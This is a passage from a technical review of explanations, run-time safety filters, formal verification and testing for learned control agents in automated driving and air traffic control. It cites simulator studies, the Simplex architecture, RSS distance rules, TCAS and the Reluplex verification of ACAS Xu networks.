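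In a study of 26 participants, Hamm found that understanding improved by 19 to 61%, depending on the task. Trust rose by 0.22 on a five-point scale, and satisfaction was between 0.44 and 0.63.

The abstract calls this an expert study, but the participants came "from industry and science" and may not have included any controllers. The abstract also omits the starting scores, so a 60% improvement in understanding could mean going from 50% correct answers to 80%, or from 20% to 32%. In the second case, most answers would still be wrong.

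Trust rose by only 0.22, which is 5.5% of the distance between the lowest and highest answers. A satisfaction score of 0.44 is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5, so Hamm presumably counted from the neutral middle, which would put the average about halfway between neutral and the first positive answer. If the tasks tested what participants could work out about the agent, the thesis is more direct evidence on understanding than TAPAS or MAHALO, where controllers only reported how well they understood. Trust barely rose while understanding improved, which is another reason not to use one as a measure of the other. Hamm did not set out to measure whether people accepted good advice and rejected bad advice.

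### Telling drivers what or why

Driving researchers have compared two kinds of explanation: why the car needs help and what that means for the driver. None of the experiments described here depended on how the car had learned to drive, so their findings apply to reinforcement learning agents only as evidence about the message on the display.

In *Exploring the Impact of Interpretable Information Types on Driver's Situational Awareness* (2024), 20 people aged 22 to 29 used a simulator in which the car drove itself through a city at 50 km/h. The car issued a takeover request 100 to 150 metres before a junction, which left about 7 to 11 seconds. The driver then had to follow the route on the central screen by turning left, turning right or going straight on. Each person drove once with each of four messages. The table shows how many went the correct way and how much higher they rated their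 own situational awareness than with the takeover request alone.

| Message | Awareness rating | Went the right way |
|---|---|---|
| "Take over" only | | 4 of 20 |
| Why the system had failed | +3.75 | 7 of 20 |
| What the failure led to | +5.05 | 14 of 20 |
| Both | +5.65 | 18 of 20 |

Drivers who had learned only why the system had failed did no better than guessing among three directions, which would succeed about a third of the time. Yet they felt significantly more aware than drivers who got no explanation. Judged by those ratings alone, the message would have looked successful. Learning the consequence was plausibly more useful than learning the cause, because knowing that the car has lost sight of the lane markings doesn't help a driver decide where to steer. The staff in TAPAS also cared more about effects than reasons.

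The experiment is small and measures success unusually, by whether drivers followed a route on a screen, not by how quickly they reacted or whether they avoided a hazard. Some messages may have worked better just because they drew attention to that screen.

*Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), a published dataset from a larger simulator experiment, records how 64 drivers handled the car with either a basic display or one with explanations. Drivers with explanations did not take over significantly faster, whether or not the takeover was planned. But their steering varied 58% less and their sideways speed 46% less, which suggests a smoother takeover.

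Drivers with explanations also reported much higher trust and perceived safety before, during and after the task. If the ratings were normally distributed, the average driver with explanations gave a higher rating than about 92% of the drivers without them. The reported comparison can't show whether the explanations produced appropriate trust, although the description of the dataset suggests they may have. Appropriate trust would fall when the car performed badly, but the comparison was between two displays, not between a reliable and an unreliable car.

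Something like this may have happened in an earlier simulator experiment, in which half of the 40 participants learned the reason for each takeover request. They reported a better understanding of the system than the others did, but overall the explanations changed neither trust nor acceptance. After a takeover caused by roadworks, trust fell only in the group that had the explanation, which is reasonable if the car really cannot handle roadworks.

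### Explaining before or after the car acts

In *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), 32 people rode in a simulated automated car that met events such as a swerving vehicle or a police car with its siren on. The car gave no explanation, explained its action beforehand, explained it afterwards, or explained and then asked for permission. People trusted the car more and liked it better when it explained beforehand. The timing made no difference to their anxiety or mental workload.

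These are measures of trust and liking, so they do not show that anyone made a better decision. The car can also give an explanation beforehand only when it can wait. In one of the events, the car asked whether it should slow down for a vehicle with flashing hazard lights. At 30 m/s, the car would travel 60 metres if the driver took two seconds to answer.

When danger is immediate, a future car might block or take over the driver's controls, and it can only explain why afterwards. *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving to Support Driver Understanding* (2025) tested three text explanations for such interventions with 46 participants in two simulated situations. The wording affected participants' behaviour and opinions. An explanation given after the emergency manoeuvre can still influence what the driver does on regaining control.

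The best timing also depends on the driver. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) calls for takeover requests that adapt to the situation and the driver's state and mental workload, because takeover times vary widely with the person, the surroundings and what the driver was doing. A developer would have to test that such a system recognises distracted drivers correctly, since a mistake could give them a long message when they have little time to read it.

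### Overreliance

The table shows which of the four outcomes the main experiments measured. A dash means the published results described above do not include that outcome.

| Experiment | Liking | Trust | Understanding | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | Opinions | Opinions | Opinions | Malfunctions noticed, without a comparison |
| MAHALO | Agreement with advice | – | Self-rated | – |
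| TU Wien | Satisfaction | Rated | Task-based gain | – |
| "What" and "why" messages | – | – | Self-rated awareness | Direction taken |
| 64 drivers | – | Rated | – | Steadiness of steering |
| Explanation before or after | Preference | Rated | – | – |

None of these studies gave people a mixture of good and bad advice, with and without explanations, and then counted how often they rejected the good advice and accepted the bad. The studies therefore don't show whether explanations reduce overreliance, which means accepting an agent's wrong action without checking it when a check would have revealed the error. The persuasive explanation in the first table would have scored well on most of the measures they used.

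Overreliance is well documented for older automation that did not use reinforcement learning. *Heading Toward Trusted ATCO-AI Systems* (Zhong, Goh and Woo) reviews experiments in which operators checked the original information less often with automation than when they did the task by hand, and even less often when the automation was more reliable. Checking less saves effort most of the time, but operators can miss errors that the original information would reveal.

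People can also trust a tool too little. Zhong and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman in which controllers did not rate their trust in a conflict-detection tool highly, even though it was right every time. False alarms can lead people to ignore later warnings, including correct ones. An explanation has to counter both too much trust and too little, so it can't simply aim to raise or lower trust.

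Fennedy and colleagues worry that controllers under stress will accept advice without enough scrutiny, and propose explanations that adapt to the situation. Their interviews show that this would be hard, because controllers were least interested in an explanation when the advice matched their own plan, which is also when they have the least reason to check it. A short fact that counts against the suggested action, such as "level below occupied", might prompt them to check. A developer could test this by planting errors in a simulator.

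### Loss of skill

Controllers in the TAPAS conflict resolution trial discussed at length what would happen if they only monitored the system. They expected to lose their expertise over time and become unable to take back control safely in a complex situation. They wanted the system to warn them when it malfunctioned, and they wanted enough training to stay able to take over.

This was the opinion of experienced staff, and no three-day trial could have tested it. The successful malfunction runs don't contradict it, because those controllers had spent their careers resolving conflicts by hand. The runs don't show how controllers would do after several years of monitoring, or if they had only ever monitored.

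Real failures would be too rare to keep anyone in practice. Suppose a controller monitors 20 conflicts a shift for 200 shifts a year, and the agent fails once in 10,000 conflicts. The controller would have to step in about once every two and a half years. A more reliable agent would make traffic safer on most days but give the controller even less practice.

Explanations might help people keep their knowledge, since six of Fennedy's eight controllers wanted them to learn from the advice. Two of the eight said explanations mattered more after live work than during it. But a controller who reads why an agent turned an aircraft does not practise finding the turn with two minutes left. To measure the loss of skill, an air traffic service could test one group of controllers who work with the agent and another who work by hand on the same simulated failures every few months. It could also have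 the first group regularly handle traffic without the agent, and check whether this keeps their results from falling.

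## Safeguards that act when no person has time

In the motorway example, the driver has 1.1 seconds to decide before the car must brake. An air traffic controller with two minutes left before a head-on collision has about five seconds to decide. When nobody can decide in that time, safety depends on a run-time safeguard, a separate mechanism that checks, changes or replaces the agent's action while the agent operates.

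### A checker and a backup

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot blacked out while turning an F-16, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The cockpit's spoken warnings and the instructor's radio calls could not help an unconscious pilot. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The same arrangement works when a reinforcement learning agent is flying instead of a person.

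In the Simplex architecture, the agent proposes an action, a monitor tests whether that action is safe, and a backup controller takes over if it is not. The backup is simple enough to verify, and the monitor doesn't need access to the inside of the agent's network, so developers can retrain the agent without verifying the safeguard again. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as limiting the agent's authority, not making the agent verifiable. Hobbs and colleagues add that developers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a safeguard.

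In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the agent take control again and retrains it to make it safer. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the backup is safe, so the backup can be more complex than the original design allowed.

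The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, no controller can save a car that is two feet from a wall at 100 mph, even though it hasn't hit the wall yet. One solution is to simulate the backup from the state the agent's action would lead to, and to reject the action if the backup would fail. For a car, the simulation can end when the car has stopped. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) relies on this endpoint to obtain a provably valid safeguard for a simulated car. An airliner can't stop in the air, so its backup has to lead to something like a flight level free of traffic, which other aircraft may enter later.

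The same paper also tests a neural network that predicts whether a state is safe. The network greatly reduced violations but could not guarantee safety. Wang and colleagues' free-flight agent uses a learned safeguard of the same kind, a threshold on safety-related Q-values.

A backup that reads the same faulty data as the agent may make the same mistake. For example, if the backup's only information is the agent's list of detected objects, it will miss every pedestrian the agent misses. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicating computers does little against such shared faults, but that using different algorithms or sensors reduces them.

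### The closest permitted action

Switching to the backup can be abrupt. A car might brake hard because the agent chose a speed that was slightly too high. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, distinguish three ways to intervene. Masking removes unverified actions before the agent chooses, replacement substitutes a verified action, and projection applies the permitted action closest to the agent's choice:

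u = the action u′ in U_safe(s) that minimises ‖u′ − u_agent‖².

U_safe(s) is the set of actions that pass the check in state s. If the agent's action is in the set, it goes through unchanged.

The check often uses a control barrier function. This is a safety margin h(s) that stays at or above zero while the system is safe, and each action must satisfy

h(s′) ≥ (1 − k) × h(s).

Here s′ is the next state, and k, between 0 and 1, is the share of the margin that one step may use up.

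A poorly chosen margin can make the check trigger too late. Suppose a car at 20 m/s is 60 m from a stationary obstacle and the agent acts every 0.1 seconds. If h is the distance to the obstacle and k is 0.2, the check allows that distance to shrink by up to 12 m in the next step, and the car covers only 2 m. At that speed, the car first fails the check about 10 m from the obstacle. It needs 50 m to stop when braking at 4 m/s², so the check triggers 40 m too late.

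A better margin is the distance left over after braking, which is 60 − 50 = 10 m.

| Action for 0.1 seconds | Margin afterwards | Permitted if k = 0.2 (at least 8 m) | Permitted if k = 0.1 (at least 9 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 7.5 m | No | No |
| Hold speed | 8.0 m | Yes | No |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 9.0 m | Yes | Yes |

When the agent chooses to accelerate, the filter holds the speed if k = 0.2 and brakes at 2 m/s² if k = 0.1. A smaller k therefore makes the filter intervene earlier. Switching to the backup would have meant braking at 4 m/s².

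Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to many vehicles at once. Their filter simulates every vehicle braking to a standstill along its route and uses the smallest gap during braking as the margin. If all the vehicles can brake safely now, braking will still be safe at the next step, so the filter always has a permitted action left. Filters that look only one step ahead can run out of permitted actions in dense traffic and lose their guarantee.

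Filters also have to account for delayed observations. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) develops filters that tolerate them and tests these filters in the CARLA driving simulator. Delay is a larger problem in an air traffic system that updates only every 30 seconds.

### A safe distance behind another car

The obstacle in the example does not move, but a car usually follows another car. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) at the driver-assistance company Mobileye introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, defines how much distance the rear car needs:

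d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_brake) − v_f² / (2 a_front).

The minimum distance between the cars assumes a worst case in which the front car, initially travelling at v_f, brakes at a_front, while the rear car, initially travelling at v_r, accelerates at a_accel throughout its response time ρ and then brakes at only a_brake. If the calculated distance is negative, the minimum is zero.

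Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The minimum distance is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m.

The same formula gives about 118 m when the average human takeover time of 2.72 seconds replaces the 0.5 seconds. A machine can drive much closer because it responds sooner, but a person could not take over from it in time at that shorter distance.

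While the gap is at least 40.4 m, the agent may act freely. Once it is smaller, the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or more after the response time, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, provided the assumptions hold. If the front car brakes harder than assumed, at 10 m/s², the rear car could hit it at about 23 km/h. Assuming unlimited braking would remove this risk but increase the gap to 65.4 m, and they say that treating every car ahead as stationary would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the assumed values.

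When two cars approach each other in the same lane, both need room to stop. With the values above and both cars braking at 4 m/s², they need 130.8 m. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the rules for both directions of travel.

The RSS rules are meant to ensure that an automated car does not cause a crash. They do not guarantee that it will never be in one, because a car surrounded by motorway traffic can't escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

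### Limits on average harm

A filter corrects an agent after it has chosen an action. Constrained reinforcement learning tries to make the agent choose better in the first place. The designer gives harm its own cost c, separate from the reward r, and sets a limit L:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ L.

E stands for the average over many journeys. A common method subtracts a penalty from the reward,

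λ × (E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] − L),

and raises λ whenever the agent exceeds the limit. The designer then doesn't have to guess how many points a collision should cost, as with the −100 in the closed-zone example.

The limit applies only to the average collision rate. Suppose it allows one collision per 100 journeys, and another car cuts in on 1% of journeys. An agent that collides every time a car cuts in, and never otherwise, meets the limit exactly. On a road where cars cut in on 5% of journeys, the same agent collides at five times the limit.

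The effect can be large. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared several agents on a two-lane road in CARLA, first in ordinary traffic and then with neighbouring cars that sometimes forced a lane change. The table gives the share of test drives without a collision.

| Agent | Ordinary traffic | Forced lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 8.6% | 5.0% |
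| Constrained training | 96.9% | 37.9% |
| Tries actions in order of Q-value until one passes a safety check | 100% | 38.0% |
| A rule-based driver takes over when needed | 89.1% | 78.1% |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 100% | 92.9% |

One method uses a safe-distance rule, similar in purpose to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in both the reward and the choice of action. If the first action breaks this rule, a network trained without that action chooses from the rest.

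The safety check did no better than constrained training once cars forced their way in. A check on each action helps only if a safe action exists. In Yan and colleagues' table of permitted actions, the agent may only hold its speed when all four neighbouring cars are too close, and holding speed is then at best the least bad option. In the simulation, the cars travelled at no more than 10 m/s and the agent received their exact positions, so real traffic would be harder.

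A car can also avoid collisions and still fail to complete its journey. In a task where the car had to leave the motorway, the version with the rule-based driver avoided collisions in 97.8% of drives but took the exit in only 0.1%. The version with the safety check avoided collisions in 99.7% and took the exit in 42.3%, while Yan and colleagues' method achieved 100% and 80.2%. The agent without a safeguard never took the exit, so the safeguards may not have caused the missed exits.

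### Cars on a roundabout

Xu and colleagues tested their filter on simulated copies of a roundabout and a junction in Aachen, Germany. They first trained agents with different rewards and let them drive without the filter. On the map where they had trained, agents with a common reward for keeping clear of other cars and the lane edges collided 0.86 times per kilometre. Agents with a reward based on the new braking margin collided 0.05 times per kilometre, with nearly the same flow of traffic. But on the other map, where they had not trained, even these agents collided 0.59 times per kilometre.

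With the filter, the agents had no collisions on either map. In a test based on recorded roundabout traffic, with 1,264 human drivers and 115 km of driving, the filtered agents also had none, and their median travel time was 14% shorter than the human drivers'.

So a filter need not cause delay, but the comparison favours the agents because they shared their positions and routes instantly, which human drivers cannot do. Driving 115 km without a collision shows with 95% confidence only that the agents collide less than about once in 38 km, so the safety claim depends almost entirely on the proof. The proof assumes that every vehicle cooperates and moves exactly as the model predicts. It also covers only the moments when the filter runs, ten times a second. At 50 km/h, a car moves 1.4 m between those moments, far more than the required 10 cm gap between vehicles.

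Travel time and collisions do not measure passenger comfort. Xu and colleagues do report that some other filters switched to full braking far more often than theirs, which passengers would notice.

### Drones that receive false positions

In air traffic, a filter of the same general type gave no measurable benefit. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, ran simulations of about 65 small delivery drones with unreliable satellite navigation. Once a second, a trained agent made each drone slow down, hold its speed or speed up. The simulated errors were the worst possible, and made nearby drones appear further away than they were.

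Zongo and Wei compared two safeguards. Both worked out the most dangerous positions and speeds consistent with the faulty data. The action filter then tested the agent's choice against a barrier condition one second ahead and applied the closest permitted action. The observation filter gave the dangerous positions to the agent and let it choose the action.

| | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
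| Near collisions per run, average over all error levels | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Near collisions per run, accurate navigation | 0.02 | 0.08 |

A near collision meant coming within 100 metres. The action filter's results did not differ significantly from those with no filter, even at a setting where it overruled almost every action. Zongo and Wei explain that the agent had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps, and that a rule with a one-second lookahead interrupted those plans. The rule was also designed by hand, and the filter had only three actions to choose from.

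This fits Xu and colleagues' criticism of one-step conditions. Their own filter looks ahead until every car has stopped, but the drones could not stop because their minimum speed was 7.5 m/s. A filter for aircraft would need to look ahead to some other safe end point.

The observation filter also has drawbacks. With accurate navigation, near collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per run, but this is a rise from two cases to eight over 100 runs and could be chance. Zongo and Wei also expect drones to slow down earlier and more often, which would lengthen flights, but they did not measure by how much. The observation filter also offers no guarantee, because its effect depends on how the agent responds to the altered positions. An action filter can come with a proof, which may matter more to an assessor than the observation filter's better average.

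### Situations unlike the training data

If the altered positions are unlike anything in the agent's training data, the agent may respond unpredictably. A detector can compare each situation with that data and activate the backup when the two differ too much.

Checking each input separately is not enough. Suppose faster aircraft in the training data usually flew higher, with a correlation of ρ = 0.9. A detector can measure how unusual a pair of values is by

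D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²),

where x and y are the numbers of standard deviations by which speed and height differ from their averages. An aircraft two standard deviations faster and two higher than average has D = 2.1. One that is two faster but two lower has D = 8.9, although neither value is unusual by itself.

Another method trains several copies of the agent from different starting weights and raises an alarm when they disagree. It can miss errors that all the copies share. If a no-fly zone never moved during training, as in Mehmeti and colleagues' experiment, the copies may all fly around its old location after it moves, so the alarm would not go off.

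Making a detector more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of those but also raises a false alarm in 1% of familiar situations. In a million situations, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct.

At a false alarm rate of 1% per decision, a driving agent that acts ten times a second would trigger 360 false alarms an hour, while an air traffic agent that acts every 30 seconds would trigger about one. These alarms would tend to come in clusters, because consecutive situations are similar. A car that braked for every false alarm would endanger the traffic behind it, whereas an air traffic system could pass the conflict to the controller if enough time remained.

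An agent can act well in an unfamiliar situation and badly in a familiar one. For example, the aircraft that weaves along its route to collect the bonus for rejoining it does so in situations it has met thousands of times.

### The last layer in the air

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) commands a climb or descent in the last half-minute before a possible collision. It works independently of the controller and any agent advising them. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft to work out how soon a collision could occur. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends. ACAS X, a newer family of systems, takes its advice from tables that engineers computed in advance from a mathematical model. The tables minimise an expected cost, as reinforcement learning can, but no agent learned them by trial and error.

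TCAS is meant to prevent collisions, not to keep aircraft at their normal separation. When two airliners, each flying at 450 knots, are 30 seconds from meeting head-on, they will come within 5 nautical miles of each other in ten seconds. If one immediately starts climbing and the other descending, each at 1,500 feet a minute, they will be only 500 feet apart vertically by then, half the required 1,000. A conflict-resolution agent that leaves the problem to TCAS has therefore already failed at its task of maintaining separation.

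A late instruction from the ground can also conflict with the system's command. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. A controller had told one crew to descend, and they kept descending after their TCAS commanded a climb. The other aircraft was also descending, as its own TCAS had commanded. An agent that suggests a turn or descent in the last half-minute could create the same conflict, so it should stop advising aircraft that are under a TCAS command.

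Even if the last layer works well, a worse agent means more collisions. Suppose TCAS fails to prevent a collision in one in 20 of the cases that reach it. If the agent leaves one conflict in 1,000 unresolved, one conflict in 20,000 ends in a collision, but if it leaves one in 100 unresolved, one in 2,000 does. The layers may also fail together, for example when an aircraft reports the wrong height to both.

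A safeguard can make a learning agent worse. If the simulator includes TCAS and the reward penalises only collisions, the agent may not learn to keep aircraft apart, because TCAS will usually prevent the collisions. Xu and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when they trained their agents with the filter switched on. They deducted points in proportion to how much the filter changed each action, so that the agents learned to propose actions it would accept.

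### Explaining an overruled action

Suppose a car is 38 m behind another, both at 20 m/s, and the agent chooses to accelerate. The safeguard brakes because the minimum distance is 40.4 m. A split reward, a saliency map or a written reason from the agent would explain why the agent chose to accelerate, but not why the car braked. The person needs to know that the safeguard overruled the agent and which rule it applied.

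| | Car | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's action | Accelerate | Descend 1,000 feet |
| Action applied | Brake at 4 m/s² | Stay level |
| Rule | Gap of 38 m is below the 40.4 m minimum | Level below is occupied |
| Assumption behind the rule | The car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | Traffic positions are at most 30 seconds old |
| In control now | Backup, until the gap is safe | Controller |

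The driver can read only "Braking: too close", and only after the braking has begun, so the full entry belongs in the log. An air traffic controller with several minutes left could read the second column before giving an instruction, and might know that the aircraft below is about to leave its level.

Methods that explain only the agent can give wrong answers about the filtered system. If the filter replaces every choice from gentle braking to full acceleration with firm braking, a small change in the agent's inputs may change its choice but not what the car does. A developer who wants a counterfactual about the car's behaviour therefore has to run the agent and the filter together. A decision tree fitted to the filtered actions would describe the car's behaviour well but would not show how often the agent was wrong.

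An observation filter can make an agent's explanation conflict with the display. In Zongo and Wei's recommended setting, the filter can move each drone's reported position 42 metres towards the other along each axis. An explanation such as "slowing down because the other drone is close" would then match the agent's input, but the display would show the two drones well apart. The display would have to show that the agent was using the worst-case position.

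Operators and assessors should also see how often each rule overruled the agent, and whether that number rises after retraining or on a new route. A car that the safeguard corrects 50 times an hour may ride as smoothly as one that it corrects once a month, so a passenger cannot tell from the ride which agent constantly depends on the safeguard's assumptions.

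## Tests, proofs and the safety case before use

A proof that a safeguard works applies only while its assumptions hold, so someone has to assess the agent, the safeguard and those assumptions before the system is used in real traffic. Testing, expert review and mathematical proof each cover a different part of that assessment. A safety case combines them into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

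### Thirty million hours without a failure

Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate of λ times an hour and each failure is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in n hours is then e^(−λn). A tester who has seen none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would give such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The limit is the rate at which

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n.

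The earlier limits for the Tempe route and for the filtered cars in Aachen follow the same rule.

If the illustrative target is one failure in 10 million hours, the tester needs 30 million hours without a failure, which would take a thousand cars more than eight years at ten hours a day. A single failure during testing raises the requirement to about 47 million hours. Air traffic builds up hours faster because a sector holds many aircraft at once. With 12 aircraft at a time, 100 sectors running day and night would log 30 million flight hours in just under three years. However, flights in the same sector share weather and an agent, so they are not independent and provide less evidence than the same number of independent flights.

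Strictly speaking, retraining the agent also resets the count to zero. A developer who retrains every few months could never reach the target on real roads or in real airspace. A thousand copies of a simulator, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would simulate 30 million hours in 12.5 days, but the result would describe the agent's behavior only in the simulator.

### Choosing scenarios and searching for failures

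Most hours of driving or flying contain nothing that could go wrong, so a tester can save time by testing only the situations that matter. The overall failure rate is a sum over types of situation,

λ = r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + r₃p₃ + …,

where r is how often a type occurs per hour and p is the chance that the agent fails in it. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once in 1,000 hours. To keep failures from cut-ins below one in 10 million hours, the agent must fail in fewer than one cut-in in 10,000, and showing that takes 30,000 simulated cut-ins without a failure. At a minute each, they take 500 hours instead of 30 million.

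The saving depends on knowing r from recorded traffic and on having a complete list of situations. If the list omits a situation that occurs once in 100,000 hours, and the agent fails in a tenth of those cases, this situation alone produces ten times the permitted number of failures. More testing on the listed situations would not reveal these failures.

Testers can also make rare disturbances common and correct for it afterwards. Suppose pilots take more than a minute to respond to one instruction in 10,000. The tester makes them do so in half of 1,000 runs and gives each resulting failure a weight equal to its real probability divided by its probability in the test, which is 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. If 50 runs with a late pilot end in a loss of separation and no others do, the estimated failure rate is

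50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000 instructions. Ordinary testing would need about 100,000 runs to see one such failure. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) cites work that improved estimates of collision risk with the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the test probabilities automatically to produce more of the informative runs.

A failure search looks for disturbances that make the agent fail. The search program can itself be a reinforcement learning agent, rewarded for causing a loss of separation. Its reward should also favour likely disturbances, because otherwise it would find absurd failures, such as five pilots ignoring their instructions at once. The search can find combinations that a person would overlook. Suppose one pilot in 50 responds 30 seconds late and one in 10,000 responds a minute late. If the delays are independent, two pilots will both be 30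 seconds late in about one case in 2,500, which is four times as likely as one pilot being a minute late. A tester who varied one delay at a time would never try that combination.

A failure found by a search proves there is a fault and is usually a good clue to its cause. Because the search chooses its cases deliberately, the number of failures it finds, even if zero, doesn't show how often failures would occur in use. Finding none is stronger evidence of safety if the same search has found faults that the tester planted in an earlier version.

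The simulator's errors affect the results of all these methods. If simulated cars brake better on wet roads than real ones, running more simulations makes the results more precise but doesn't correct the error. An agent trained in the same simulator may also have learned to rely on the error. The tester therefore has to compare the simulator with evidence from outside it.

### Sitting the trainee controllers' exam

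Counting losses of separation leaves out much of what makes air traffic control safe, so Project Bluebird had instructors grade AI agents as they would grade trainees. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the five-month basic course at NATS, the company that handles en-route traffic over the UK. Trainees on the course use an invented sector called Medway. The course content follows requirements set by the UK regulator, and 15 workshops with controllers and instructors determined which of those requirements a machine should meet.

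An agent can practise on about 30 exercises of increasing difficulty before its exam, which consists of three 30-minute exercises that its developers have not seen. An instructor watches each run and grades safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor reads the reports together and decides whether each competency is satisfactory, and the agent has to pass them all. The exam leaves out radio communication and human factors, such as how a trainee copes with mistakes.

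Carvell and colleagues tested whether instructors could grade machines consistently by having at least seven instructors independently rate each of 19 scenarios, some run by trainees and others by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, and Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group, was 0.64. Both measures are 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was far above chance and no worse for machines than for people, but a correlation of 0.59 still allows instructors to differ considerably in how harshly they grade. By the standard formula for combining raters, the average of seven instructors would have a reliability of about 0.9. Each exam run had only one observer, so the assessor's review matters.

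Neither agent tested in the exam used reinforcement learning. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts and from training materials. Falcon uses optimisation to adjust each aircraft's planned waypoints and levels.

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
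| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Both agents failed on safety, even though neither let two aircraft get too close. Controllers have to ensure separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if a pilot responds late or nobody gives another instruction. The assessor counted six occasions when Hawk did not ensure separation, and one unsafe clearance. By the 3/n rule, 90 minutes without a loss of separation would show only that losses occur less than twice an hour. The instructors learned far more from the same 90 minutes because they also graded risks that did not lead to a loss of separation.

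Carvell and colleagues checked their simulator against the one at the training college by replaying the instructions from 46 training runs. The average error was about a quarter of a nautical mile laterally and less than 40 feet vertically. In the worst of the three exercises, 8% of aircraft exceeded the error limits of 2.5 nautical miles or 500 feet, and staff checked by hand that these errors had not created or removed any conflicts. The comparison left out aircraft that had received types of instruction the agents don't use, and it did not test the simulator against real flights.

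The exam would work unchanged for a learned agent because instructors grade only what the agent does. Bluebird's reinforcement learning agents are not ready to sit it, since Carvell and colleagues trained them on one or two aircraft. A pass would also be weaker evidence of competence for a learned agent than for a trainee. A person who handles the three exercises well will normally handle small variations too, but a network may not, so examiners would need to test it on many versions of each exercise with slightly different routes, speeds and delays.

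Hawk's developers used the written feedback to change its logic, so that it identified conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance. With a learned agent, they would have to change the reward or the training traffic and then retrain it, which could make other behaviour worse. The instructors' comments would be most useful for rewriting rewards that give no credit for a safety margin. If the agent is then tested again on the same exercises, its improvement is weaker evidence than a good result on new ones.

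### Proving a property of a network

Testing can only sample an agent's inputs, but some questions about a network have an answer for every input at once. Suppose an agent turns whenever the value

f(d) = 4 − max(0, d − 6)

is positive, where d is the distance to another aircraft in miles. To prove that it turns at every distance up to 8 miles, two cases are enough. Up to 6 miles, the second term is zero and f is 4. Between 6 and 8 miles, f is 10 − d, which is at least 2. Two short calculations have covered infinitely many distances. If somebody claims that the agent turns at every distance up to 12 miles, the second case gives a counterexample, because at 11 miles f is −1.

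The function max(0, x) is a ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks. Once each ReLU is fixed as either on or off, the network is a set of linear equations that a program can solve. But the number of combinations of on and off doubles with every ReLU, so a network with 300 of them has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to avoid most of these cases and applied it to ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had computed its advice as a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for certified aircraft computers, and trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in under 3 megabytes. The networks therefore learned from examples, not by trial and reward. They resemble a reinforcement learning agent in their form, because each takes in numbers such as distance, angle and speed and gives every action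 a score. (The five actions are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to either side.)

The program starts with the linear equations, lets the ReLUs be wrong temporarily, and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into cases only when repeated repairs fail. Fixing about 10% of the ReLUs often resolved all the others.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
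| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the good side of a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 | 110 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (one of two versions) | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
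| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time | – |
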